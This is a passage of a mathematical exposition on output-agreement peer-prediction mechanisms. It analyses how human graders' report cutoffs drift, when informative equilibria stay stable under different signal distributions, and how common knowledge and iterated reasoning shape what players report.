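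The case ρ = 1/2 shows how much the shortcut matters. Suppose the cutoffs in the population are spread evenly between 0 and some number c. A grader with signal c expects her peer's signal to average c/2, with symmetric uncertainty around it. Because c/2 is also the midpoint of the peers' cutoffs, she thinks L and H are equally likely, so c is the best response to the whole mixture. As graders reconsider and adopt the current c, the older cutoffs make up a shrinking share of the total, and the spread stays even while c grows in proportion to eᵗ. A population that starts with everyone at 0.1 follows almost the same path, and its average cutoff stays very close to the 0.1 × eᵗ of the simplified equation.

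The reports change more slowly, however, because graders who have not yet reconsidered still give out Hs.

| Time | Share of H, simplified equation | Share of H, mixture of cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

The correction makes the decline more gradual but does not change its endpoint. It matters most for noisy signals. Under the simplified equation with ρ = 0.1, only 1% of reports are H after 0.39 units of time. But about two thirds of the graders would not yet have reconsidered by then, and their reports alone would keep the share of H above 30%. The simplified speeds are therefore unreliable when the drift is faster than the rate at which graders reconsider.

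People may not adjust gradually. In *Selection Dynamics, Asymptotic Stability, and Adaptive Behavior*, Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1994) ran an experiment to compare an inertial dynamic with a myopic one, in which players best respond to what has just happened. The inertial dynamic predicted the outcomes more accurately. In some games, an equilibrium can be stable under one dynamic but not the other, because players who all jump at once can overshoot it. In OA, the same equilibria are stable under both. A higher cutoff among peers always raises the best response, so nobody jumps past the equilibrium. If every grader reconsidered in every round, the cutoff in the example would go 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, and about 1% of reports would be H after five rounds.

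We can therefore be more confident about the direction of the drift than about its speed. The cutoff can only go up or down, so any rule that moves it towards higher pay moves it the same way. Sandholm makes the same point about two-strategy coordination games, in which payoffs push the population away from the mixed equilibrium to one of the pure ones. But if graders adjusted in proportion to their gain, the drift would be slow at both ends. The gain from raising one's cutoff slightly is small near 0, because G is close to 1/2, and small again at very high cutoffs, because hardly any essays lie there. H could then remain rare for a long time without disappearing.

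To explain drift, we have to specify how people learn, because assuming only that they learn competently isn't enough to predict the outcome. Economists often model competence as *no regret*, which means that in the long run no fixed strategy would have earned a player noticeably more on average. Feng and colleagues prove that for any mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret players never settle on honesty. In their proof, the two players agree in advance on a sequence of reports that ignores their signals.

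### Would graders notice the incentive?

The dynamic assumes that a grader who reconsiders can work out her best response. She could learn it from her own results, and OA gives her good feedback for this. With only two possible reports, she can infer her peer's report from whether they matched. But the incentive at the start is tiny. When everyone uses a threshold of 0.1, only the 2.8% of essays with signals between 0.1 and 0.2 are affected, and for these an L matches about 50.8% of the time and an H 49.2%. By switching from H to L on them, she gains one additional match in about 2,200 essays graded. To distinguish that from luck with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), she would have to grade more than half a million essays.

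Nobody grades that many essays, so private experience cannot start the drift from a threshold of 0.1, but it could continue the drift from a larger one. When others use a threshold of 0.74, which the top 30% of signals exceed, the best response is about 1.48. Switching to 1.48 earns one more match in about 50 essays, a difference a grader could detect after roughly 1,600 essays. That is still a lot for one student, but not for a paid worker who labels images all day.

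Published results make the incentive much easier to see. Frongillo and colleagues assume that the mechanism probably shares results before everyone has settled into an equilibrium. If a course website showed that 47% of all grades so far were H, about 1,250 grades would be enough to show that L was the more common one. Even graders who knew nothing about normal distributions could easily think to enter the more common grade when in doubt, which would push the cutoff in the same direction as the exact best response. A designer who wants to slow the drift might therefore avoid publishing the distribution of reports.

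There is some laboratory evidence that groups amplify small differences in where they start. In van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), *Adaptive Behavior and Coordination Failure*, people played a game with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. Small differences in initial conditions affected which equilibrium a group reached, as a standard learning model had predicted. The game was not output agreement, and its players had no private signals to report, so the experiment supports the general mechanism but not the specific forecast for graders.

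### Could the announcement hold the cutoff in place?

Graders might also follow the teacher's rule because it is the rule. The model rules this out, since every grader who reconsiders drops the announced cutoff as soon as another one pays more. Suppose instead that some graders always obey. With ρ = 1/2 and an announced cutoff of 0.1, if three quarters obey and the rest best respond, the rest settle at a cutoff of 0.3. If fewer than half obey, the others keep raising their cutoff until they report L on every essay, because most of a grader's peers then report L whatever they have read.

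In this case, a norm therefore has to bind a majority, but not everyone. Disobeying gains almost nothing at the beginning but more as the others drift, which makes a majority harder to keep. A teacher who repeats the rule early and often therefore has a better chance than one who waits until Hs have become rare.

The announcement could also hold if graders perceive quality less finely than the model assumes. The drift starts with a grader whose signal is just above the cutoff, and there may be no such grader if impressions come in a few distinct levels. Suppose graders sort essays into poor, fair, good and excellent, each covering a quarter of the same bell curve, and the teacher asks them to report H for the top two. A grader with a "good" impression expects a peer to report H with probability 0.57, so she reports H too. She would switch to L only if more than a quarter of the graders with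 "good" impressions started reporting L, so small errors die out. Frongillo and colleagues prove that whenever a cutoff between two adjacent levels is a strict equilibrium, it is stable in this sense.

The protection depends on where the levels fall. With an odd number of levels and fairly noisy graders, the middle level spans the only point where a cutoff could stay put. Frongillo and colleagues find that the single informative equilibrium is then unstable, and the graders drift to a constant report as they do with continuous signals. With an even number of levels, the middle cutoff is stable, but the range of starting points that lead to it shrinks as graders become noisier.

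## Which information structures let an informative consensus survive?

Graders paid by output agreement can keep an informative cutoff instead of drifting to a uniform grade. This depends on G, the probability that a peer's signal is no higher than one's own, which must fall from above 1/2 to below it as one's own signal rises past the cutoff. If signals follow a bell curve, G only rises, so no such cutoff exists. Some other distributions have one, usually in a gap where few signals fall.

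When G is falling, a grader who likes an essay slightly better must conclude that more of her peers liked it better than she did. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, give an example in which this odd belief makes sense. A student who cares only about her rank in the class receives a high score. If she learns from the score mainly that the test was easy, she should expect others to have scored higher still, so the high score is bad news about her rank. They add that such beliefs go with distributions that are locally U-shaped, with few cases in the middle and more on either side.

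### Two kinds of essay

Essays have such a gap if most of them are clearly weak or clearly strong. In the running example, each signal is the essay's quality Z plus private noise, and Z and the noise each follow a bell curve with variance 1. If the noise stays the same but Z is instead +1 for a strong essay and −1 for a weak one, each with probability 1/2, then Z still has variance 1 and two graders' signals still correlate at 1/2. Frongillo and colleagues study this model as a mixture of two bell curves, in which all signals about one essay come from the same curve.

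Suppose the teacher again announces a cutoff of 0.1 and a grader sees 0.11. In the original example she expected a peer to report H with probability 0.485, so L paid more. Now her signal makes her 55% sure that the essay is strong. Peers report H with probability 0.82 for a strong essay and 0.14 for a weak one, so she expects an H with probability 0.51 and follows the rule by reporting H. Graders with signals between 0.07 and 0.1 now do better by switching from L to H, so the best response to a cutoff of 0.1 is 0.07, where before it was 0.2. The cutoff falls back towards 0, and the error halves about every 2.4 units of time, whereas on the bell curve it doubled every 0.7.

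How strongly the cutoff returns depends on the noise. Write s² for the precision of a grader's noise, which is 1 divided by its variance. A grader with signal x believes that the essay is strong with probability

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2s²x)),

and therefore expects a peer who uses cutoff τ to report L with probability

P(τ; x) = w(x)Φ(s(τ − 1)) + (1 − w(x))Φ(s(τ + 1)).

P falls as x rises, because a better impression makes a strong essay more likely. Setting τ = x gives G, and by symmetry G(0) = 1/2, so a cutoff of 0 is always an equilibrium. Whether it is stable depends on the slope of G there, which has two parts:

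1. Raising the peers' cutoff makes them more likely to report L. This adds sφ(s) to the slope, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution.
2. Raising the grader's own signal makes her more confident that the essay is strong. At 0, w rises at the rate s²/2, and a reader of a strong essay is less likely to report L than a reader of a weak one by 2Φ(s) − 1. This subtracts (s²/2)(2Φ(s) − 1).

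Together,

G′(0) = sφ(s) − (s²/2)(2Φ(s) − 1).

When signals are very noisy, the peers' cutoff matters more and the equilibrium at 0 is unstable, as on the bell curve. The slope changes sign near s = 0.88, a precision of about 0.77, and the equilibrium at 0 is stable at any higher precision. Frongillo and colleagues find the same switch numerically. The next table gives the range of starting cutoffs from which graders return to 0, calculated from the other solutions of G(τ) = 1/2.

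| Precision of the noise | Correlation between two graders | Cutoffs that return to 0 | Share of Hs at those cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.73 to 0.73 | 32% to 68% |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.98 to 0.98 | 26% to 74% |
| 4 | 0.80 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 25% to 75% |

The range of cutoffs stops growing at about ±1, the centres of the two clusters. Once the cutoff passes 1, most graders report L even for a strong essay. A grader who is certain that the essay is strong then does better by reporting L, so every grader who reconsiders switches to always reporting L. Within the range, graders keep an informative consensus although a uniform one would pay them more. With a precision of 1 and a cutoff of 0, two graders match 73% of the time, compared with 100% if both always report L. The uniform consensus is also still stable, but small errors no longer lead to it.

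This helps a teacher who wants informative grades more than one who wants a particular standard. If she asks for Hs on the top 30% of signals and the precision is 2, the graders end up giving Hs to half. The consensus then separates strong essays from weak ones, and each strong essay gets an H from 92% of its readers, but the teacher can't choose the cutoff.

The clusters also need to be of similar size, or the signals much sharper. If only one essay in ten is weak, the same calculation gives no stable informative cutoff until the precision reaches about 2.3, three times the level that equal clusters need. Below that, if a teacher announces a cutoff of 0, graders end up reporting H on every essay. At a precision of 3, there is a stable cutoff at about −0.43, and graders report L on about 9% of essays. When weak essays are rare, a grader who dislikes an essay still has reason to doubt her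 own judgment, which is also why honesty failed with generous graders and only two signals.

### Cutoffs move from peaks to valleys

A formula for normal noise explains why the shape of the distribution matters so much. If the noise has variance b² and f is the density of signals, a grader who sees x expects her peer's signal to average

x + b² · (slope of log f at x).

By Tweedie's formula, the average lies above x where the density rises to the right, because there are more essays just above x than just below it. A grader at the cutoff then expects a peer's signal to be above it and prefers H, so the cutoff falls. Where the density declines to the right, she prefers L and the cutoff rises. In both cases the cutoff moves to where signals are scarcer. On a bell curve it moves from the peak toward a tail, and between two clusters it moves into the valley between them.

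This picture is approximate, because OA depends on whether a peer's signal is more likely than not to be above the cutoff, and therefore on the median of that signal rather than its mean. In the two-cluster model, signals have a single peak until the precision reaches 1, but a cutoff of 0 becomes stable at a precision of 0.77. This happens because a slight shift in the odds towards one cluster moves the median of a peer's signal further than the mean. At a precision of 1, an extra 0.1 in a grader's own signal raises her mean estimate of a peer's signal by 0.1 and her median estimate by 0.14.

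More clusters give OA more stable equilibria. Frongillo and colleagues find that, at high enough precision, each added cluster adds two finite equilibria. With clusters centred on −1 and 1 there are three, and only the one at 0 is stable. With clusters at −2, 0 and 2 there are five, of which two are stable, at about −1 and 1. With four clusters, at −4, −2, 2 and 4, they find seven. The outermost are unstable, and stable and unstable equilibria alternate, so three of the seven are stable, one between each pair of neighbouring clusters.

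With three clusters the teacher regains some choice. If she announces a cutoff between 0 and 2, graders settle near 1 and give Hs only to the top cluster. If she announces one between −2 and 0, they settle near −1 and give Hs to the top two. So she doesn't need to know the stable cutoff exactly, but she does need to know how many clusters there are. A cutoff of 0 is the safest announcement when there are two clusters and the least safe informative one when there are three, because it then splits the middle cluster in half and any small error sends graders toward −1 or 1. Frongillo and colleagues caution that a designer cannot control whether signals form clusters and often cannot find out.

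OA therefore suits some questions better than others. Asking whether a photograph contains a dog should produce two clusters, since few photographs are borderline cases. Essay quality varies by degrees, so there is less reason to expect a gap at the teacher's chosen cutoff.

Skewness alone does not create a valley. Frongillo and colleagues replace the normal distribution of quality with a skewed one, keep the noise normal, and find a single finite equilibrium under OA. This equilibrium is unstable whatever the skew, because the condition on extreme signals still holds, and so a single crossing of 1/2 must be upwards.

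Relative to the other signals, OA's equilibrium shifts away from the longer tail, although they describe it as shifting towards that tail. One of their own propositions shows that an equilibrium lies below the median signal whenever a grader at the median expects more than half of her peers to be below her, which they expect to happen when the long tail is on the right. In an extreme case, quality follows the right half of a bell curve, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The equilibrium cutoff is then about −0.3, while the median signal is about −0.1. The cutoff is close to the peak of the distribution, as it is when quality follows a full bell curve. If a teacher announces the median as her cutoff, it will drift up into the long tail until no essay gets an H.

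### Slow drift in the tails and on flat ground

If a distribution has no valley, the cutoff keeps moving outward at a speed that depends on how quickly the signal density declines. The formula above suggests this is because a grader at a high cutoff expects her peer to be far below her only if the density declines steeply there. The table compares three shapes for the upper tail of quality, each with normal noise of variance 1. The best responses in the last row are approximations that hold at high cutoffs.

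| Upper tail of quality | Best response to a high cutoff τ | Growth of the cutoff over time t |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with variance 1 | 2τ | as eᵗ |
| Exponential, density proportional to exp(−λz) | τ + λ | as λt |
| Power law, density proportional to 1/z^α | τ + α/τ | as √(2αt) |

On a bell curve, G rises steadily to 1, and graders with extreme impressions are almost sure that no one else's is as extreme. G is constant in the exponential tail, and Morris and Shin note that it is also constant in their discrete model when the underlying quantity has a geometric distribution. When G is constant, a grader with a signal of 10 is no more confident that she is above her peers than one with a signal of 5, so the cutoff rises at a steady pace.

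Morris and Yildiz examine the power-law case, in which the common component has fat tails, so extreme values are relatively frequent. In their example, nobody knows the variance of the common component. A player with a somewhat high signal attributes part of it to her own noise and expects others' signals to be lower. A player with a very high signal revises her view of the variance and attributes almost all of her signal to an unusually high common component. As a player's signal increases, the probability she assigns to others being below her therefore rises to a maximum of about 0.74 and then declines towards 1/2.

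Under OA, the drift therefore slows but doesn't reverse, because G stays above 1/2 at every positive signal. If quality follows a Cauchy distribution, which has a power-law tail with α = 2, the cutoff takes more than 20 units of time to move from 0.1 to 10, compared with fewer than 5 in the running example. At a cutoff of 10, about 3% of essays still get an H, compared with practically none under the bell curve. A consensus that singles out the very best essays could therefore last a long time in a course where a few essays are far better than the rest.

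The far end of the scale is a completely flat distribution, in which a grader has no idea what quality is typical. Whatever signal she sees, she thinks a peer's signal is equally likely to be above or below hers, so G is 1/2 everywhere. Every cutoff is then an equilibrium, and the teacher can announce any of them. These equilibria neither attract nor repel nearby play, so a cutoff that slips from 0.1 to 0.2 stays at 0.2.

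No real distribution is flat over the whole number line, but a bell curve comes close when quality varies far more than graders disagree. In the Gaussian model, an error grows at the rate b²/a², the variance of the noise divided by the variance of quality. If quality has ten times the standard deviation of the noise, the rate is 0.01 and an error takes 69 units of time to double. If the cutoff started a tenth of a standard deviation above the mean, it would take more than 300 units for the share of H reports to fall to 1%.

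Morris and Yildiz also work through a case that is flat only in part. Usually the common component is 0 and players differ only by noise, spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. Occasionally the common component can take any value with equal likelihood. Within the usual range, the higher a player's signal, the higher she expects to rank among the others. A player with a signal outside that range knows the case is exceptional but can't tell whether she is above or below the others, so her G is 1/2. Under OA, a cutoff of 0.1 would rise to 1/2 and stop there. Graders would report L on every ordinary essay and H only on exceptional ones, which is informative, though not what the teacher announced. With a realistic distribution instead of a flat one, the cutoff would probably keep rising, but slowly.

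Rank beliefs, the economists' name for G, are central to *global games*, coordination games in which each player receives a slightly different private signal. *Common belief foundations of global games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) shows that if players are nearly certain of one another's rank beliefs, and certain that the others are too, only one action is rationalizable, meaning consistent with everyone reasoning well about everyone else. When rank beliefs are 1/2, as under a flat distribution, that action is the one with the higher expected payoff against opponents who are equally likely to choose either. In OA the two actions tie, as they do in the investment game of Morris and Yildiz when every return is 1/2. The argument that selects a single outcome in a global game therefore selects none in OA, and a continuum of cutoffs survives.

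### From two signals to a continuum

In the standard analysis of output agreement with two signals, honest reporting can survive, whereas normally distributed real-valued signals lead graders to all give the same grade. We can reconcile these results by letting the number of signals grow from two.

Frongillo and colleagues consider players who perceive m distinct levels of quality, where a higher level always shifts a player's beliefs about her peers upwards. A cutoff can lie between two levels or within one. If it lies within a level, players who perceive that level report L some of the time and H the rest.

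A cutoff within a level is never stable. For it to be an equilibrium, the players at that level must be indifferent between L and H. If slightly more of them than before report L, a peer becomes slightly more likely to report L, which makes L strictly better for all of them. A cutoff between levels k and k + 1 is a strict equilibrium when the players on each side expect their own report from a peer:

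- Pr(peer's level is at most k | own level is k) > 1/2, and
- Pr(peer's level is at most k | own level is k + 1) < 1/2.

Constant reports remain stable whatever the number of levels. A strict cutoff between levels is also stable, but a cutoff within a level is not, because of how G changes as the cutoff rises. Within a level, G rises because the borderline players' own impression stays the same and only their peers' reports change. At the boundary, G drops because the next players' impression is a whole step better.

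With only two levels, there is one boundary, and the two inequalities become Pr(L | L) > 1/2 and Pr(H | H) > 1/2, which is strong diagonalization. The standard model is therefore right about players who perceive only two things. Everyone with an H has the same impression, so no player is just above the cutoff and in doubt. Clusters have a similar effect on real-valued signals. Frongillo and colleagues point out that when the clusters are separated enough, a player's signal effectively identifies the task's cluster.

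With two levels, honest reporting can also recover from a good deal of misreporting. If graders in the running example perceive only whether an essay is above or below 0.1, Pr(L | L) is 0.685 and Pr(H | H) is 0.648. Honest reporting then recovers unless more than 27% of graders with a low impression report H, or more than 23% of those with a high impression report L.

That room for error shrinks as perception becomes finer. Suppose the bell curve of the running example is divided into an even number m of equally common levels, and the teacher puts the cutoff in the middle. With four levels, graders just above the cutoff switched to L only once about a quarter of those who shared their impression had switched. That fraction is nearly the same for every even m, and in general is about half the correlation between two graders. But each level covers fewer essays as m grows, so a quarter of a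 level becomes a smaller error.

| Number of levels | Essays in each level | Shares of Hs from which graders return to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 43.8% to 56.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 49.75% to 50.25% |

In the running example, 47.2% of reports start at H. Graders who perceive eight levels return from there to an even split, while graders who perceive ten drift until they report L on every essay. As the number of levels goes to infinity, the range of starting shares from which graders return to an even split shrinks to a single point, so the equilibrium that is stable in the two-signal model is unstable in the real-valued model.

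Frongillo and colleagues computed the equilibria for five, six and seven levels and found that stable cutoffs away from the middle appear only as the graders' noise falls. With a large, even number of levels, the cutoffs on either side of the middle become stable once two graders' signals correlate above about 2/3, and the next pair above about 4/5. These cutoffs are only a level or two from the middle, so they add little to the teacher's choice when the levels are narrow.

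How finely people perceive a task is therefore as important as how accurately they perceive it. Making graders more attentive reduces their noise, which slows the drift and widens the stable ranges, but it may also let them notice more differences between essays, which narrows the ranges. A detailed marking guide could also narrow the ranges in this way, while a checklist with a few yes-or-no items could widen them by giving graders fewer distinct impressions. Neither the theory nor the simulations settle which effect of attentiveness is larger for actual graders.

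The finite model also requires ordered signals. Frongillo and colleagues note that a single scale poorly describes someone who labels pictures as cat, dog or fish, and suggest that each category might need its own dimension. A picture that could be a cat or a dog would then lie near a border between two regions rather than near a cutoff. They leave open which borders would be stable.

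## What do players converge to if they only reason about each other?

The drift towards a constant report takes many essays, because graders adjust to one another's grades a little at a time. Someone who answers a single question has no past grades to adjust to, but she can still reason about what her partner will answer, what he expects her to answer, and so on. Waggoner and Chen examine where this reasoning leads. They study the general form of output agreement (OA), in which two players may face any question, give any kind of answer, and earn more the closer their answers are.

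### What both players know

Waggoner and Chen describe the world as a set of *states*. If the task is to label a picture, a state specifies everything about the picture, including whether it shows a dog, which breed, and whether there is grass in the background. A player's knowledge is a *partition*, a division of the states into groups. When a state occurs, she learns only which of her groups contains it, and that group is her signal.

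Suppose Ruth can tell dachshunds from other dogs, while Omar can only tell dogs from everything else. One partition is *coarser* than another if each of its groups is a union of the other's groups, so Omar's partition is coarser than Ruth's. The *common-knowledge partition* is the finest one that is at least as coarse as every player's own. Here it has two groups, "dog" and "not dog". When the picture shows a dog, both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The breed is not common knowledge, because Omar doesn't know it.

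Common knowledge can disappear even when both players know a lot. Suppose there are three states, and Ruth recognises state 1 but cannot tell 2 from 3. If Omar can tell all three apart, the common-knowledge partition is the same as Ruth's. But if Omar recognises state 3 and cannot tell 1 from 2, the only common-knowledge group contains all three states. In state 3, both players know that the state is not 1. But Ruth thinks it might be 2, and in state 2 Omar would think it might be 1, so she can't be sure that he has ruled out 1. In general, two states belong to the same group whenever a chain of such confusions connects them, even if neither player would mistake one for the other.

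### How specific an answer is

Someone who recognises a woodcock can answer "woodcock", "bird" or "creature". All three are true, but they use different amounts of what she knows. Waggoner and Chen call this the *specificity* of an answer, and they define it using a *query*, a rule that assigns a correct answer to every belief a player might hold. A strategy is specific to a partition of the possible states if the player answers the query as though she knew only which group contains the true state. The partition cannot be finer than her own, since she would not know which of its groups contains the true state.

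Ordinary honesty is the most specific strategy, because the player uses everything she knows. The least specific strategy treats all states as one group, so the player gives the answer that the prior implies, whatever she has seen. An answer based on common knowledge lies between these two and can coincide with either.

Specificity allows a player to give vague answers but not false ones. In Waggoner and Chen's example, a player knows that today is 2 August. She may answer as though she knew only the month or only the season, but never as though it were January. She must also be consistent, so if she says "summer" on 2 August, she can't say "August" on 3 August.

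### An equilibrium that always exists

Waggoner and Chen prove that if the reward falls strictly as the distance between answers grows, OA always has a strict equilibrium in which both players answer from common knowledge. This holds for any query with one correct answer per belief, and for any information structure. The proof has three steps:

1. In every state, both players know which common-knowledge group contains it.
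2. Both can therefore work out the same beliefs from that group alone, apply the same query to them and arrive at the same answer.
3. The distance between their answers is then zero, and a player who changes hers alone increases the distance and earns less.

In the picture example, both players answer "dog", although Ruth knows that it is a dachshund.

The proof doesn't depend on the answer being correct, so it holds for any rule that assigns one answer to each common-knowledge group. With two groups and two possible answers, there are four such rules: the correct one, its reverse, and the two that assign both groups the same answer. All four are strict equilibria and pay the full reward, so the payments give players no reason to settle on the correct rule, though the wording of the question does.

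OA can also elicit more than common knowledge when the information structure is favourable. Common knowledge is what it can guarantee without any assumption about the players' information. In the first worked example with two graders, honesty was a strict equilibrium even though every combination of impressions was possible and nothing beyond the prior was common knowledge. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) is therefore too strong in describing OA as eliciting only common knowledge, and so is *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) in calling OA games "disguised guessing games", in which players do best by guessing the majority opinion.

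### Why no payment rule can guarantee more

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no mechanism without verification can improve on this guarantee for every information structure. Their argument uses an expert among people who know nothing. Suppose Ruth can tell a woodcock from a snipe, but Omar sees only a blur. Omar's answer, or the odds with which he chooses it, must then be the same for both birds. Ruth's pay depends only on their two reports, so her expected pay from each possible report is also the same for both birds. If "woodcock" is her best report when she sees a woodcock, it is also her best report when she sees a snipe. No payment rule, even one tailored to the information structure, can therefore make her strictly prefer the truth in both cases.

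A flat fee avoids the problem only in a weak sense, because Ruth neither loses nor gains by being honest. Other mechanisms avoid it by assuming there are no players like Omar. Waggoner and Chen's *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013), an earlier version of the work, compares these assumptions. The peer prediction method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser requires a designer who knows the information structure, and different signals must lead a player to different beliefs about the other player's signal. Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for both their answer and a prediction of everyone else's, requires a large group in which people draw the same conclusions if and only if they have the same signal. The expert example violates the requirements of both methods, because Ruth's belief about Omar is the same whichever bird she sees.

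*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) instead assumes that people who know more also know what people who know less believe. Its example is the question of which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida. An expert who knows the answer can also guess what everyone else will say, so she may say Florida too if she is paid for agreement. The paper's mechanisms ask for both her own answer and her prediction of the less informed answers, which lets the payer reward the two differently.

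OA makes no such demands, and its guarantee about common knowledge can be enough. Waggoner and Chen point out that private information may be hard to distinguish from noise in crowdsourcing, and that the relevant common knowledge is what the actual players share. Ornithologists, for example, could all answer "woodcock". The designer then has to know enough about the players to recruit the right ones.

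### When players share only the prior

The guarantee is weak because noisy observations rarely leave anything common knowledge. If two players each have finitely many possible signals and every combination has some chance of occurring, however small, neither player can rule out any signal the other might have received. The common-knowledge answer is then the one they would give from the prior alone. That answer may be sensible in general, but it is the same for every task, so the designer learns nothing about the particular essay.

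Information theorists call this the *common part*, the most detailed thing that two people can each work out from their own data and be certain to agree on. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) explains that, under mild conditions, it exists only if some function of one person's signal correlates perfectly with some function of the other's. When the signals follow a bell curve, no such functions can correlate more strongly than the signals themselves. Two graders whose impressions follow a bell curve therefore have no common knowledge about an essay beyond the prior, whether those impressions correlate at 0.1 or 0.99.

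The information that remains common knowledge is often trivial. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, evaluators can see an essay's length without error, judge its writing with 90% accuracy and judge its quality with 70% accuracy. Length is unrelated to quality, and half of all essays are good. If everyone notices the length, it is the only common knowledge, and evaluators who rely only on common knowledge would give every essay a 50% chance of being good. Two evaluators always match if both report on length, 82% of the time if both report on writing, and 58% of the time if both report on quality.

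Small errors can also break the formal guarantee. Suppose each grader misreads the length of one essay in a thousand. Length is then no longer common knowledge, and the guaranteed answer to "is it long?" becomes the same for every essay. Yet honest reports about length would still match 99.8% of the time and form a strict equilibrium. Similarly, when essays form two clusters, graders can keep a stable, informative cutoff even if the cluster each essay belongs to isn't common knowledge. Without common knowledge, informative answers are no longer guaranteed, but players may still give them.

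### Reasoning to the wrong answer

To find out which equilibrium players would reach, Waggoner and Chen consider a process they call *player inference*. Ruth starts by planning to answer honestly. She then works out Omar's best response to this plan, her own best response to that, and so on. They illustrate the process with three abstract states, which correspond to the graders' situation as follows.

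| State | Probability | Essay | Ruth sees | Omar sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | weak and messy | weak | messy |
| 2 | 0.35 | strong but messy | strong | messy |
| 3 | 0.25 | strong and neat | strong | neat |

Ruth follows the argument, so she always knows whether the essay is weak or strong, but she ignores presentation. Omar notices only presentation. Both graders are asked whether the essay is more likely weak (L) or strong (H), and each earns 1 if their answers match. These are the partitions that left no common knowledge about which of the three states holds, so the answer based on common knowledge alone is H, which has a prior probability of 0.60.

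If Ruth is honest, she reports L for weak essays and H for strong ones. The reasoning then runs as follows.

| Step | Grader and impression | Chance that the other reports L | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Omar, messy | 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53 | L |
| 1 | Omar, neat | 0 | H |
| 2 | Ruth, weak | 1 | L |
| 2 | Ruth, strong | 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 0.58 | L |
| 3 | Omar, messy | 1 | L |
| 3 | Omar, neat | 1 | L |

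Omar's best response in step 1 is also his honest answer, so the reasoning follows the same path if it starts with him. Both graders end up reporting L for every essay, which is wrong 60% of the time. In state 3, both are certain that the essay is strong but report that it is weak. Ruth does so because the essay might be messy, in which case Omar would probably think it weak, and Omar does so because he has worked out that Ruth will always report L.

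Each step raises the chance of a match, from 0.65 when both are honest to 0.75 when Ruth switches, and to 1 when Omar follows. Waggoner and Chen's earlier version proves that such reasoning always converges in OA. Both players receive the same pay, so one player's best response never lowers the other's expected pay. Their expected pay can only rise, up to a ceiling, until neither could gain more than a negligible amount by switching. This process doesn't favour accuracy. It led from honest reports to both players always reporting L, although always reporting H would also have paid 1.

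A different payment rule would not fix this. Waggoner and Chen show that with three or more states, no choice of distance and reward ensures that reasoning from honest answers always reaches the common-knowledge equilibrium when the query asks for the most likely value or the median. Suppose Omar knows everything and reports honestly. For the reasoning to end at common knowledge, Ruth's best response must be the most likely value given what she knows. The payment must therefore reward her for naming Omar's most likely report, and any payment that does this produces the outcome above in the three-state example. (With two possible values, the median and the most likely value are the same.)

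Waggoner and Chen add that the example can become arbitrarily bad. Suppose there are 100 states, each with a probability of about 1% and slightly less likely than the one before, and the essay is weak only in state 1. Omar cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on, while Ruth recognises state 1 but cannot tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on. If Ruth is honest, Omar's best response is to report L in states 1 and 2, because state 1 is slightly more likely than state 2. Ruth's best response is then to report L in states 2 and 3 as well, which leads Omar to report L in states 3 and 4. After 100 steps, both report L for every essay, although 99% of essays are strong. In state 50, each grader knows that the essay is strong, knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels, but the cascade still reaches them because this chain of knowledge eventually ends.

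A grader must reason through all 100 steps to get there. Graders who stopped after ten would report L only in the first 11 states. The three-state example is more worrying in practice because it takes only three steps of reasoning.

### Averages under squared-distance pay

Reasoning does lead to common knowledge if players report an average and lose pay in proportion to the squared distance between their reports. A player's best response is then the expected value of her partner's report, so each step of reasoning takes the expectation of the previous step's result.

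Suppose a weak essay is worth 0 and a strong one 1, and Ruth and Omar report the expected quality of an essay from the same three states. Ruth starts honestly, with 0 for a weak essay and 1 for a strong one. Omar expects a messy essay to get 0.35 / 0.75 ≈ 0.467 from her and a neat one to get 1. Ruth knows that every weak essay is messy, so she now reports 0.467 for it. For a strong essay she reports

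(0.35 × 0.467 + 0.25 × 1) / 0.60 ≈ 0.689.

The next steps follow the same pattern.

| Step | Grader | Report after the worse impression | Report after the better impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ruth | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Omar | 0.467 | 1 |
| 2 | Ruth | 0.467 | 0.689 |
| 3 | Omar | 0.570 | 0.689 |
| 4 | Ruth | 0.570 | 0.620 |
| 5 | Omar | 0.593 | 0.620 |
| 6 | Ruth | 0.593 | 0.604 |
| Limit | both | 0.600 | 0.600 |

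Every two steps, the gap between Ruth's two reports shrinks to 2/9 of its size, which is the squared correlation between "strong" and "neat". The average report over all essays stays at 0.60, because averaging expectations gives the same result as averaging the original values. Once the gap is gone, Ruth must therefore report the prior mean of 0.60 for every essay, and the designer learns nothing about their quality even though she knows it exactly.

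The general result comes from Samet's *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors* (1998). He imagines asking Eve what return she expects on a share, Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, Eve what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. If there are finitely many states and the players never rule out the true one, the answers converge to a value that is common knowledge. If the players share a prior, this value is the expected return given only what is common knowledge. Without a shared prior, the limit for some quantities depends on the order of the questions. The proof treats each player's beliefs as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states. A common prior is a distribution that every player's chain leaves unchanged.

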